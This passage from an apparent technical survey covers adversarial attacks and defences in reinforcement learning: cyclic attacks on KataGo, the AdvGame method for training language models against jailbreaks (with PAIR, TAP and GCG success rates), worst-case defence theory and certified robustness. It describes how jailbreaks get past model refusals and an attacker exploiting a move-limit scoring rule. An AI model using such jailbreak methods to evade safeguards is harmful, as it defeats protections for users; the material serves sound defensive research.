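For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues started with the undefended KataGo of 2022 and its original attacker. In each round, they trained the victim until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new victim. Games against the attacker made up 18% of the victim's training games. The rest were self-play, to preserve its general skill.

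With 256 visits of search, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it practised on, but rarely 100%. It remained vulnerable when it searched very little. The final victim could also beat all the earlier attackers, because the training data still included games from every previous round.

Each new attacker found another version of the cyclic trap, with a ring of a different size, a ring in a different position, or a different group inside it. The attackers weren't returning to attacks that used to work, and the victim hadn't forgotten its old opponents. Human players find the versions about equally easy to stop, but what the victim's network learned about one version didn't carry over to the next.

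The last attacker in the loop won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. A new attacker, trained without ever playing the intermediate victims, won 81% at 512 visits. Its training took about 1,400 GPU-days, slightly under 5% of the victim's 28,300. The victim's total includes all of KataGo's original training. The nine rounds of extra defence added only about 6,600 GPU-days, so the new attacker needed roughly a fifth as much compute as they did.

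The loop did bring some protection. When the victim used 4,096 visits, the fresh attacker won only 4% of games, and more training didn't help it. Another new attacker won 91% at 512 visits but also failed when the victim searched more. More search had not stopped the original attacker from beating the undefended KataGo. But the protection depends on the attacker, since the last one in the loop still won often at high search. The final victim was also weaker at ordinary play, losing 66% of games to the undefended KataGo when each used 4,096 visits.

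Three of the nine attackers did poorly even against the victims they had trained on. A designer who stopped after one of those rounds might have concluded that the victim was safe. Tseng and colleagues think these attackers had got stuck in training, because the last attacker beat all the victims, including those three, even when the victims searched deeply.

Unless researchers watch for problems in training, an attack may fail only because the attacker trained badly. At one stage, the gift attacker learned to drag games out until they reached the move limit, when the training program would score the unfinished board. It did this in 59% of its games. The researchers cut the share to 22% by counting these games as losses for the attacker, and then to zero by penalising them more heavily than an ordinary loss.

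### A different kind of network

Wang and colleagues had found the cyclic weakness in several Go programs, and Wu suspected that the type of network was the cause. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and the rule might fail when the group forms a large ring. As a third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

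The original attacker won 2.5% of its games against the transformer program at 512 visits without having trained against it. After more training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. With half that much search, the program played at roughly the level of the best humans, by the researchers' estimate, and won two of three games against professionals.

So convolution alone doesn't explain the weakness. The test is less decisive about transformers, because the new program had only 563 GPU-days of training, compared with more than 20,000 for KataGo. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because training only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore positions that it would never create.

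### Cheap to patch, expensive to search

Once the researchers had any single attack, training the victim to defend against it took little compute. In the first round of the loop, the victim's win rate stopped rising after 14 GPU-days of practice against an attacker that had taken more than 2,200 GPU-days to train. Over the whole loop, the attackers' training used 18 times as much compute as the victims'.

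This gives Tseng and colleagues some hope that a victim could learn the general pattern by training on enough attacks, if someone could find new ones much faster. They also suggest PSRO and similar methods, which might discover attacks like the cyclic one during ordinary training. Their other suggestion is defences that keep learning while in use, so that the attacker no longer has a fixed target. They tested none of these ideas. Nor did they test the larger networks that KataGo began to release in May 2024, so their results don't settle how well a KataGo of 2026 would resist a newly trained attacker.

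### Attackers and defenders made of language

A language model can also be the victim. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and users look for jailbreaks, wordings that get round the refusal. The usual defence, much like the alternating loop, is to find jailbreaks, train the model on them and repeat. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) instead train an attacker and a defender together, updating both at every step. They call the method AdvGame and released a first version in December 2025.

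The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it without changing its meaning. The defender sees only the rewritten version. It should answer a harmless request and respond to a harmful one with something safe on a related subject. A third language model compares two of the defender's answers and picks the better one, because such models are more reliable at choosing between answers than at scoring them. This model also checks that the attacker has kept the meaning of the request.

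The attacker succeeds when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so the attacker has to make one kind of request look like the other. If the attacker's goal were simply the reverse of the defender's, it could also win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a safe refusal.

Paulus and colleagues use separate networks for the attacker and defender. An earlier method, Self-RedTeam, used one network for both roles, but they argue that a model able to write harmful attacks can't also be a safe defender. They draw training examples from a running average of each network's recent versions, which keeps sudden changes in one network from destabilizing the other.

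Paulus and colleagues argue that this game has a single equilibrium if each policy is a table with a separate entry for every input. The defender sees the rewritten request before it answers, so it can choose the best answer to each request without guessing the attacker's strategy, as a player must in rock, paper, scissors. The argument assumes that the wording of a request is enough to tell whether it is harmful. In practice, both players are neural networks, so the defender still learns mainly from the requests the attacker happens to produce.

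The researchers tested the finished defenders with three published attacks that adapt to the model they target. PAIR and TAP use a language model to repeatedly revise a readable request based on the victim's answers. GCG uses the internals of the victim's network to choose text to add to the request, and this text often looks like nonsense. The researchers also used AdvGame's own attacker, with ten attempts per request. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded.

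| Model | Defence | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | original model | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvGame | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | original model | 42.5 | 49.0 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Self-RedTeam | 23.7 | 34.5 | 25.3 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | AdvGame | 9.1 | 12.8 | 24.4 | 9.7 |

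AdvGame did far better than either alternative against PAIR and TAP. GCG still succeeded about a quarter of the time, and against it AdvGame did no better than Self-RedTeam on one model and only slightly better on the other. Paulus and colleagues designed the defence for readable attacks, and the attacker in their training loop never produced text like GCG's.

PAIR, TAP and GCG adapt their wording to the victim, but they follow fixed procedures and don't learn from one request to the next. AdvGame's attacker learns, but it came from the same training run as the defender, which had trained against it throughout. None of these tests trained a new attacker against the frozen defender, which is how Tseng and colleagues tested the Go program after its nine rounds of training.

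## Which defence holds against every allowed attack, and when can it be computed?

Attacking a finished defence gives only an upper bound on its worst-case value. To find a lower bound, the designer has to consider every allowed attack. This means working out the worst attack on each candidate policy, then choosing the policy with the highest value under its worst attack. In the payoff table with three defences, this rule immediately gives defence 3.

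McMahan and colleagues define the defence problem this way. Let $V_1(\pi,\nu)$ be the victim's value and $V_2(\pi,\nu)$ the attacker's expected total of its own reward. The victim looks for

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in BR(\pi)}V_1(\pi,\nu),\qquad BR(\pi)=\arg\max_{\nu}V_2(\pi,\nu).$$

For each policy $\pi$, $BR(\pi)$ is the set of attacks that are best for the attacker, found by solving its meta-MDP. If several attacks tie, the formula uses the one that hurts the victim most. The victim then picks the policy with the highest value under that attack. Game theorists call the result a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, where "weak" refers to the pessimistic rule for ties.

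The problem is simpler if the attacker only wants to do damage. Its gain is then exactly the victim's loss, so the game is zero-sum, and the formula becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu}V_1(\pi,\nu),$$

with the minimum over every allowed attack. Ties no longer matter, because all the best attacks cost the victim the same.

In this case the victim can look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy $\pi^*$ and an attack $\nu^*$ such that neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. Let $v$ be the victim's value at this equilibrium. Since the attacker can't gain by switching from $\nu^*$, $\pi^*$ is worth at least $v$ under any attack. Every other policy is worth at most $v$ against $\nu^*$, so none has a better worst case than $\pi^*$. This is useful because there are many algorithms for finding zero-sum equilibria, whereas McMahan and colleagues know of no general method for finding weak Stackelberg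 equilibria.

### Giving the victim a turn

In the meta-MDP, the victim's policy is a fixed part of the attacker's environment. To search for a victim policy, McMahan and colleagues add a fifth sub-step in which the victim chooses its action just after receiving its observation.

The result is a turn-based game in which the attacker sees everything and the victim sees only the observation that the attacker lets through. McMahan and colleagues call it a partially observable turn-based stochastic game.

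If the environment's true state is visible and the attacker can't falsify it, the game resembles backgammon. The players take turns, chance plays a part and nothing relevant is hidden. Such games are much easier to solve than games with hidden information, so whether a designer can compute the defence depends largely on which kind of game it is.

### Does the guarantee hold whatever the attacker wants?

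McMahan and colleagues write that the defence achieves at least the game's optimal value "regardless of the attack". This follows from the definition of that value when the attacker only wants to do damage, but not for other attackers, because the minimum in the definition then covers only the attacks that best serve the goal the designer has assumed.

In this invented example, a delivery robot can take a northern or a southern route, and an attacker can steal its parcel or wreck the robot. The table gives the victim's value.

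| Route | Attacker steals | Attacker wrecks |
|---|---|---|
| North | 8 | 0 |
| South | 6 | 5 |

Suppose the designer expects a thief, who on either route gains 3 from stealing and only 1 from wrecking. The thief will always steal, so under the definition the designer picks the northern route and the game has a value of 8. If a vandal comes instead, the victim gets 0. A designer who had prepared for an attacker who only wants to do damage would have picked the southern route and guaranteed the victim 5.

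So a designer who wants to guarantee a minimum value against every allowed attack should assume a purely hostile attacker, whatever real attackers are likely to want. Against the thief, this caution lowers the victim's value by 2. Assuming a particular goal may give a higher value, but the victim then relies on a guess about the attacker's motives.

### Working backwards from the last step

If the attacker is purely hostile and can't falsify observations, the designer can find the defence by backward induction, which means solving the last step first. Suppose the victim acts only once. Action a gives a reward of 10, b gives 6 and c gives 0, and the attacker can only turn a into c. Choosing a yields 0 because the attacker will replace it with c. The best defence is therefore to choose b, which guarantees 6.

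If nobody attacks, the defence earns 6, while an unprotected victim would earn 10. Whether giving up these 4 points of reward is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is. If an attacker is present with probability $q$, choosing $a$ earns $10(1-q)$ on average, which is more than 6 when $q$ is below 0.4. The worst-case defence does not depend on $q$, so it can be a poor choice when attacks are rare and the possible loss is bearable.

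Now suppose the victim acts twice. Its first action takes it to one of three rooms. In room 1, the victim chooses among a, b and c under the same rules as before, so the room is worth 6. The reward is 1 in room 2 and 8 in room 3, and the attacker can't interfere in either. At the first step, the attacker can turn d into e.

| First action | Pays now | Leads to | Guaranteed there | Total if unchanged | Guaranteed total |
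|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 3 | room 1 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| e | 4 | room 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| f | 0 | room 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Action d guarantees only 5, because the attacker can replace it with e. The immediate reward would then rise from 3 to 4, but the victim would end up in a room worth 1 instead of 6. Under the defence, the victim chooses f, which gives no immediate reward but guarantees 8.

Without an attacker, the best plan is d followed by a, for a total of 13. The best attack on this plan leaves d unchanged and turns a into c, which reduces the victim's total to 3. A designer who protected only the second step would choose d followed by b, hoping for 9, but the attacker would cut the total to 5 by replacing d. The full defence gets 8 with or without an attack, which is 5 less than the best plan gets when nobody attacks.

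For a task with $H$ steps, the same calculation is

$$V_h(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{a^{\dagger}\in\mathcal{B}(s,a)}\Big[r_h(s,a^{\dagger})+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,V_{h+1}(s')\Big],$$

starting with $V_{H+1}=0$ after the last step. Here $a^{\dagger}$ is the action that reaches the environment, and the average is over the next states $s'$ that it may lead to. The victim doesn't need to randomise here.

McMahan and colleagues extend the formula to attacks on states and rewards by adding a minimum at each point where the attacker can interfere. For example, if the attacker can move the victim after a step, $V_{h+1}(s')$ becomes the lowest value among the states the attacker can move the victim to from $s'$.

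In a reward attack, the formula counts the reward the victim receives after tampering. The defence may therefore avoid states where the attacker can falsify the reward, even if the real outcomes there are good. If a trained policy doesn't use rewards to choose its actions, a designer who cares about real outcomes may do better to leave reward attacks out of the calculation.

### Lava, with and without a defence

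McMahan and colleagues tested their methods on the ten-by-ten lava grid, where the victim's best policy has a value of 3. They computed the best attack on this policy for each attack surface separately. In every case, the attacker caught the victim in the top-right unguarded region and stopped it from reaching the goal.

The attack on observations lowered the victim's value to −100. Each step into lava carries a penalty of 20, so the false observations led the victim into lava five times. The attack on actions pushed it in eight times, for a value of −160. The attack on states did the least damage, leaving the victim with 0, even though putting the victim directly in lava sounds like the greatest power of the three. The victim walked out again, and the penalty presumably applies only to a move into lava.

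The defence algorithm then found a path between the two unguarded regions. On this path the victim never enters a cell where the attacker can act, so none of the three attacks, including the one on observations, can affect it. The path takes no more moves than the original, and the victim's value is again 3.

This case is favourable because a safe path of the same length exists, so the protection doesn't reduce the victim's reward. If the shortest safe path were two moves longer, the victim would reach the goal on move 20 and still earn 1. If it were four moves longer, the run would end before the victim reached the goal. If the two regions met and blocked the way, the worst-case defence might be to stay in the starting cell and earn 0, the same reward as switching the robot off.

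The defence also required exact information about where an attacker could act. One grid with a known map of safe cells illustrates the method well but provides little evidence about the practical drawbacks of such defences.

### Cases that a computer can solve

The grid calculation is small, with at most 50,000 comparisons for an attack on actions. There are 100 cells, 20 steps and at most 25 pairs of chosen and replaced actions to compare in each cell at each step. In general, the work grows only polynomially with the number of states, actions and steps. The method requires that the victim can see the true state and that the attacker can't falsify it. If the attacker can change rewards, there must also be finitely many possible rewards.

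A similar result holds for tasks with no fixed end. Under the same conditions, and with a purely hostile attacker, McMahan and colleagues show that an optimal defence can follow the same rule at every step and can be computed in polynomial time. The computing time depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick, whose work on turn-based games McMahan and colleagues cite, prove a polynomial-time result for a constant $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, standard methods have to look further ahead, roughly 100 steps for $\gamma=0.99$ and 1,000 for $\gamma=0.999$.

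The framework also covers a team of victims if the designer treats the team as one victim with a joint action. But the number of joint actions grows quickly with team size. If each robot has five actions, five robots have 3,125 joint actions and ten have almost ten million. The best defence may also require the robots to coordinate their choices.

These tractable cases are closely related to an older model, the robust Markov decision process. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* describes it as a model in which the agent sees the true state, but the transition probabilities can be the most harmful ones in a given set. Engineers use the model when they don't know a physical quantity exactly, such as the mass of a robot's arm.

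An attack on actions has the same structure. For each state and action, the set contains one possible outcome for every action the attacker could substitute, and the designer again takes a maximum over actions and a minimum over the set. An attack on states also fits, since it changes where the victim ends up. A designer can use methods built for uncertain physics to defend against a deliberate attacker, because the calculation needs only the possible outcomes and is the same whether an attacker or bad luck selects the worst one.

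A victim that doesn't know the environment can instead learn the defence, also in a polynomial number of interactions. McMahan and colleagues point out that the victim needs an algorithm in which each side learns separately, because it sees only the effects of the manipulations and can't expect the attacker to cooperate. In practice, the designer would supply a simulated attacker and freeze the policy before deployment.

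Learning while in service is riskier, and a guarantee for the final policy does not cover losses during learning. Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues (2025), in *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes*, studied an attacker who knows how the defender learns and plans around it. In their experiments, this attacker did significantly better against a naive learning defender.

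### When the attacker wants something other than damage

McMahan and colleagues say that in tasks of fixed length, backward induction also finds the optimal defence against attackers with other goals. A small invented example suggests this claim is too strong.

Suppose the attacker can swap the victim's first action and so decide whether the victim goes to room X or room Y. In Y, the victim gets 10 and the attacker gets 3. In X, the victim can share, which gives each side 5, or spoil, which gives both 0. Backward induction starts with X, where the victim should share. The attacker then prefers X, where it gets 5 instead of 3, and the victim gets 5.

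But the victim can commit in advance to spoiling in X. The attacker would then get 0 in X, so it chooses Y, and the victim gets 10. This commitment is the better defence by McMahan and colleagues' definition. Backward induction doesn't find it because it fixes the victim's choice in X before considering how that choice affects the attacker's earlier move. Freezing the policy makes the threat believable, since the victim can't change its mind on reaching X.

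Randomising can also help. Suppose the rewards are changed so that in Y the victim gets 1 and the attacker gets 3. In X, the victim can either keep 10 and leave the attacker with 0, or yield the 10 to the attacker and get 0. If the victim always keeps, the attacker chooses Y and the victim gets 1. If it always yields, the attacker chooses X and the victim gets 0. If it yields 31% of the time, the attacker chooses X, where it expects 3.1 rather than the 3 it would get in Y, and the victim expects 6.9. McMahan and colleagues' conclusion that randomising has no benefit can therefore be relied on only when the attacker is purely hostile.

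Neither problem arises in the zero-sum case, because a threat that hurts the victim would help the attacker. But the examples show what a designer could gain from knowing the attacker's goal. They also show that this gain is harder to compute than the published theorem suggests.

Researchers have tried several ways to defend against an attacker whose goal is unknown. One, cited in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026), is to list possible attacker types, each with its own reward, and minimise the defender's worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between what the defence achieves and what the best defence would have achieved if the type had been known.

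Their own model is zero-sum. A network's defender decides which machines to protect, and an intruder already inside plans a route to a critical machine. The defender's choice changes the environment in which the intruder plans, whereas the robot in the grid acts step by step. They compare an intruder who knows exactly which machines are protected with one who has only a probabilistic belief about this and one who knows nothing. The fully informed intruder corresponds to the attacker in McMahan and colleagues' game, and the other two show how much a defender gains when the intruder lacks that information.

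*Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) takes a third approach for groups of small power sources that operators run together. The defender keeps a belief about the attacker's type and updates it after each episode. It calculates a Stackelberg action from this belief, and a learning agent adjusts the action to the measured voltages. If the belief is right, the defence can be less cautious than one that assumes a purely hostile attacker. However, an attacker can mislead the defender by imitating another type, as in the security games.

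### Why false observations make the problem hard

McMahan and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately optimal defence becomes NP-hard once the attacker can falsify observations, and that it remains NP-hard when neither side may use memory. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists think none exists.

The proof turns an existing hard problem into a defence problem. It starts with any partially observable decision process in which each hidden state $s$ always produces the same observation $o(s)$, such as a robot finding its way around a building where ten rooms have identical doors. The matching defence problem has the same rooms, actions and rewards, but the victim would see which room it is in if there were no attack. The attacker's allowed set in each room contains only the picture of the door, so the best defence is exactly the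 best policy for the original robot. A fast method for every defence problem would therefore also solve every problem of this kind, which earlier work had shown to be NP-hard.

The attacker in this proof has only one option in its allowed set, so the difficulty comes entirely from what the victim can't see. The designer's problem can therefore be hard even when the attacker is weak or predictable.

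This attacker isn't allowed to show the truth, but allowing it to do so wouldn't make the problem easier. If no true room looks like one of the door pictures, the victim can respond to a true report exactly as it would to the matching picture, so true reports can't hurt it. The attacker can still show the picture every time, so the victim can't guarantee more than before.

The NP-hardness result rules out a method that solves every such problem quickly, unless many other hard problems also have fast methods. Individual problems may still be easy. In the lava grid, a defence against false observations was obvious from the map. In the small grid with traps from the 2021 work on alternating training, a planning program found a good policy with eight memory states.

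The table summarises the cases. The first four rows assume that the victim can see the true state and that the rewards meet the conditions above.

| Can the attacker falsify observations? | Attacker's goal | Task | Computing the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | pure damage | fixed length | polynomial time by backward induction |
| No | pure damage | no fixed end | polynomial time for a constant discount factor |
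| No | something else | fixed length | backward induction is fast but can miss the best commitment |
| No | something else | no fixed end | no general method known |
| Yes | any | any | NP-hard, even approximately |

Backward induction fails with false observations because the designer can no longer choose the best action for each state independently, as they could if the victim saw the true state. If the attacker can show state 2 when the true state is 1 or 3, the victim's response to "state 2" has to serve in all three states, and improving it for one may make it worse for another.

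### A defence that counts to two

This conflict can be so strong that no single memoryless policy is best. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* proves this with the three-state example, in which the attacker can show the victim any state. In state 1, the second action earns the reward and leads to state 2, while the first leaves the victim in state 1. In states 2 and 3, the first action earns the reward and moves the victim from one of these states to the other. The second action keeps the victim in state 2 if it is there, and returns it to state 1 if it is in state 3.

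No memoryless policy is best from every state. Always choosing the first action earns 100 from states 2 and 3 but nothing from state 1, so a policy that was best from every state would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3 and also earn something from state 1. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, it can never choose the second action there, whatever the attacker shows. But the attacker can show "state 1" in those states, so the policy must also choose the first action whenever it sees "state 1". It then never leaves state 1 and earns nothing from there.

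The definition that McMahan and colleagues use avoids part of this difficulty because it requires the highest value from a given distribution of starting states. Each policy then has a single score, so a designer can trade a loss from one starting state against a gain from another. In the example, a policy that picks the first action 90% of the time, whatever the observation, is worth about 61 from state 1 and 66 from the other two, while one that picks the actions equally often is worth only 50.

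A victim that counts its steps can do far better by ignoring all observations, taking the second action twice, and then taking the first action forever. Taking the second action twice brings it to state 2 from any start. From state 1, it moves to state 2 and stays; from state 2, it stays for both steps; and from state 3, it goes to state 1 and then to state 2. After that it earns 1 at every step. With $\gamma=0.99$, this plan is worth about 99 from states 1 and 3 and 98 from state 2, regardless of what the attacker shows.

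Most of the loss in this example comes from forbidding memory, and only a point or two from the attacker. Zhang and colleagues suggested policies with memory for later work, and McMahan and colleagues let both sides use the full history in their general definition for the same reason. The plan works so well because each action has a predictable effect in these states. If chance moved the victim around, the victim would lose track of its state and need some reliable information.

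### When the attacker can't change the right answer

A line of work from 2024 and 2025 argues that such conflicts are rare in realistic tasks. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) assumes that every false state the attacker can show has the same best action as the true one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, develop the idea for a wider range of learning methods. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the reward that the victim can expect without an attack if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. Their condition keeps only the false states in

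$$\mathcal{B}^*(s)=\Big\{s'\in\mathcal{B}(s):\ \arg\max_a Q^*(s',a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\Big\}.$$

If the attacker can show the agent only states from this set, the policy that is best without an attacker is also the best defence. It chooses the right action even when it sees the wrong state, so making the agent robust doesn't reduce its reward. This follows almost directly from the condition, and the more important question is how often the condition holds.

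Li and colleagues argue that the exceptions make up a negligible part of the state space in complex tasks, and report that standard attacks on images usually leave the best action unchanged. That is plausible for faint noise, since a slightly grainy picture of a ball shows the ball in the same place. Also, if the value of each action changes smoothly from state to state, two actions are almost equally good near the point where the best one changes, so choosing the wrong one there does little harm.

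The condition fails when the attacker can change what an image shows. For example, erasing a pedestrian from a camera image changes the best action from braking to driving on. The condition also fails in the three-state example, where the best action in state 1 differs from that in the other states. A small part of the state space can still matter a great deal if the agent passes through it on every run or if the attacker can steer the agent there.

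If the best ordinary policy is already robust, something else must explain why trained agents fail. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to how agents learn. Standard training reduces the average error in an agent's estimates, but a low average can hide large errors in a few states. An estimate that is perfect in 999 states and off by 10 in one has an average error of only 0.01, yet an attacker needs only that one state. Li and colleagues therefore train agents to reduce an approximation of the largest error instead. If their explanation is right, the exact solution would be safe, and the weakness comes from the learned approximation. This is more hopeful than a built-in conflict between robustness and reward, but it applies only to attackers who meet the condition.

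Outside that condition, designers of large systems must accept approximate equilibria. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) models a zero-sum game between a detector and an attacker who feeds false data to a navigation service. It expands each side's set of policies in stages, much as PSRO does, and uses linear programming to find the equilibrium at each stage. The final value is a guarantee only if the search for new attacks finds the best one each time.

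### When the attacker can do too much

Enlarging the allowed set can lower the value that the victim can guarantee, but never raise it. In the one-step example, the victim guarantees 6 when the attacker can turn a into c. If the attacker can also turn b into c, the guarantee drops to 0. The defence is still optimal, since no policy guarantees more, but it is worthless. McMahan and colleagues warn about this situation at the end of their paper.

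*Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) proves that an attacker who randomly disguises the environment while the victim trains can cause losses that the victim can't avoid, even if it knows exactly how the attack works. Suppose that two versions of the environment are equally likely and need different policies, but look the same once disguised. The victim will then prepare for the wrong one at least half the time.

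The same calculation shows which improvement in detection would help most. In the example where the attacker can turn both a and b into c, a monitor that protects b would raise the guarantee from 0 to 6, while one that protects a would raise it to 10.

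## What can be guaranteed for a large neural-network policy?

Backward induction works through the states one by one, which is impossible when each state is a screen image and a neural network picks the actions. For such policies, researchers look for a certificate, a proved lower bound on the victim's performance under every attack of a stated kind and size. Unlike the Stackelberg defence, which finds the best policy, a certificate only evaluates an existing one, so another policy might guarantee much more.

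The main certificates for large neural-network policies cover small changes to observations. Some prove that such changes can't alter the victim's action at a particular step, and others give a lower bound on the reward for a whole episode.

### Passing bounds through a network

A per-step certificate starts with the range of observations the attacker could show. Interval bound propagation then calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each unit in the network could take. In an invented example, a car's network has one input, the sensor reading $x$, and two hidden units, $h_1=2x$ and $h_2=\max(0,\,x-0.5)$. The network scores braking as $3h_1-h_2$ and driving on as $h_1+2h_2$, and the car takes the action with the higher score.

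| | Reading of exactly 1 | Attacker can shift it by 0.1 | Attacker can shift it by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 2 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 1.2 to 2.8 |
| $h_2$ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Score for braking | 5.5 | 4.8 to 6.2 | 2.7 to 8.3 |
| Score for driving on | 3 | 2.6 to 3.4 | 1.4 to 4.6 |

With a shift of at most 0.1, braking scores at least 4.8 and driving on at most 3.4, so the car is certain to brake. With a shift of 0.4, the ranges overlap and the certificate fails. The car would still brake, because braking scores higher at every reading from 0.6 to 1.4. The calculation does not show this because it combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, although no single reading produces both. A missing certificate is therefore not evidence that an attack exists.

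A designer can use such bounds without retraining the network. In CARRL, a method from 2020, the agent takes the action whose score has the highest guaranteed minimum. But the score is only the network's estimate of future reward, as Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2022) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, so a guaranteed score doesn't guarantee the reward.

### Training for tighter bounds

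Ordinary training leaves the ranges so wide that they rarely prove anything. The work that introduced the "similar actions" training, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gives a reason to narrow them. Let $D$ be the most that any allowed false observation can change the victim's action probabilities, measured by total variation distance. The victim's loss of value from any state is then at most

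$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}\,D,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, ignoring its sign. As a guarantee this is about as weak as Liu and colleagues' bound for partial control: with rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, it is informative only if $D$ is below about 0.5%. It does give a target for training, which is to make $D$ small.

For an agent that always takes the action with the highest score $Q$, that means keeping the same action on top. Zhang and colleagues add this penalty to the usual training loss:

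$$\sum_s\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in\mathcal{B}(s)}\;\max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\,-c\Big\}.$$

Here $a^*$ is the top action in the true state $s$, and the bracket is positive if another action ranks above $a^*$ in some false state $\hat s$. The small constant $c$ removes the incentive to widen the lead of $a^*$ once it is safely ahead.

One version of the training looks for the worst $\hat s$ with a gradient search. The other uses a convex relaxation, which replaces the network's nonlinear functions with simpler bounds that a program can handle exactly. The relaxation gives an upper bound on the penalty, so training that lowers the bound also limits the penalty. Agents trained either way kept a perfect score of 21 in Pong when an attacker could change each pixel by 1/255 of the brightness range, but the certificate covered every step for the agent trained with the relaxation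 and no steps for the agent trained with the search.

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, a 2021 paper, put interval bounds directly into the loss. Their method, RADIAL, penalises overlap between the range for the chosen action $a$ and the range for each alternative $y$:

$$\big[Q(a)-Q(y)\big]_+\cdot\big[\overline{Q}(y)-\underline{Q}(a)+\eta\big]_+$$

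The bars mark upper and lower bounds, $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\eta$ is a safety margin equal to half the first factor. In the car example, the first factor is 2.5 and the margin is 1.25. The loss is 0 when the attacker can shift the reading by 0.1, and about 7.9 when the attacker can shift it by 0.4. The first factor keeps the loss from overlap small when two actions are almost equally good, since confusing them does little harm.

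Oikarinen and colleagues compared RADIAL with the relaxation-trained agents of Zhang and colleagues. Both sets of agents were trained for changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, the limit also used in the last two columns.

| Game | Training | Reward with no attack | Attack of 1/255 | Attack of 5/255 | Steps certified | Greedy worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | Zhang and colleagues | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,130 | 97.6% | 1,197 |
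| Bank Heist | RADIAL | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,183 | 98.1% | 1,345 |
| Freeway | Zhang and colleagues | 30.0 | 30.0 | 27.7 | 100% | 30.0 |
| Freeway | RADIAL | 33.2 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 99.8% | 33.3 |
| Pong | Zhang and colleagues | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.8 | 100% | 21.0 |
| Pong | RADIAL | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 89.4% | 21.0 |
| Road Runner | Zhang and colleagues | 45,870 | 44,300 | 3,350 | 60.2% | 0 |
| Road Runner | RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 23,820 | 99.4% | 45,770 |

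In Pong, the agent with a certificate for every step lost almost every point when the attack grew to 5/255, while RADIAL, which had fewer certified steps, lost none. A certificate for one size of attack gives no information about larger ones. The attack was also fairly weak, because it was designed only to change the agent's action, not to cause a harmful one. Oikarinen and colleagues note that it sometimes raised the reward.

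### One uncertified step

If every step in an episode has a certificate, the episode's reward is guaranteed too. The victim takes its normal first action, so it reaches the same second state as it would without an attack, takes its normal action there, and so on. Zhang and colleagues used this reasoning to guarantee the score in their Pong test games.

The argument fails at the first step without a certificate, because the victim may take a different action there and reach a state that never occurred in the normal run, where nobody has checked the bounds. If 2% of 1,000 steps lack a certificate and each allows two actions, there are over a million possible paths, and each path may contain further uncertified steps. Zhang and colleagues conclude that certifying a reward is infeasible for most reinforcement-learning tasks.

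To compute the greedy worst case in the table, the program lists the actions that the bounds can't rule out at each step, takes the one with the lowest estimated value, and continues from there. The result isn't a proven minimum, because a greedy attacker can miss the most damaging plan. When Oikarinen and colleagues compared this method with a full search on short stretches of Freeway, it overestimated the guaranteed result in 3 of 40 episodes at two of the attack sizes and matched it at the other three. In Road Runner, the greedy method gave 0 for an agent that had scored 44,300 under an actual attack. Either the attack missed something or the bounds allowed actions that no false image could cause.

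They also decline to call methods like theirs "certified defenses", because training can't provide a certificate for observations the agent hasn't yet seen. The program has to recalculate the bounds for each new observation.

### Adding noise to every observation

Kumar and colleagues avoid the problem by certifying the total reward directly, so individual actions are free to change. Their method, policy smoothing, adds random noise to each observation before the network receives it:

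$$\bar\pi(\cdot\mid o_t)=\pi(\cdot\mid o_t+\Delta_t),\qquad \Delta_t\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

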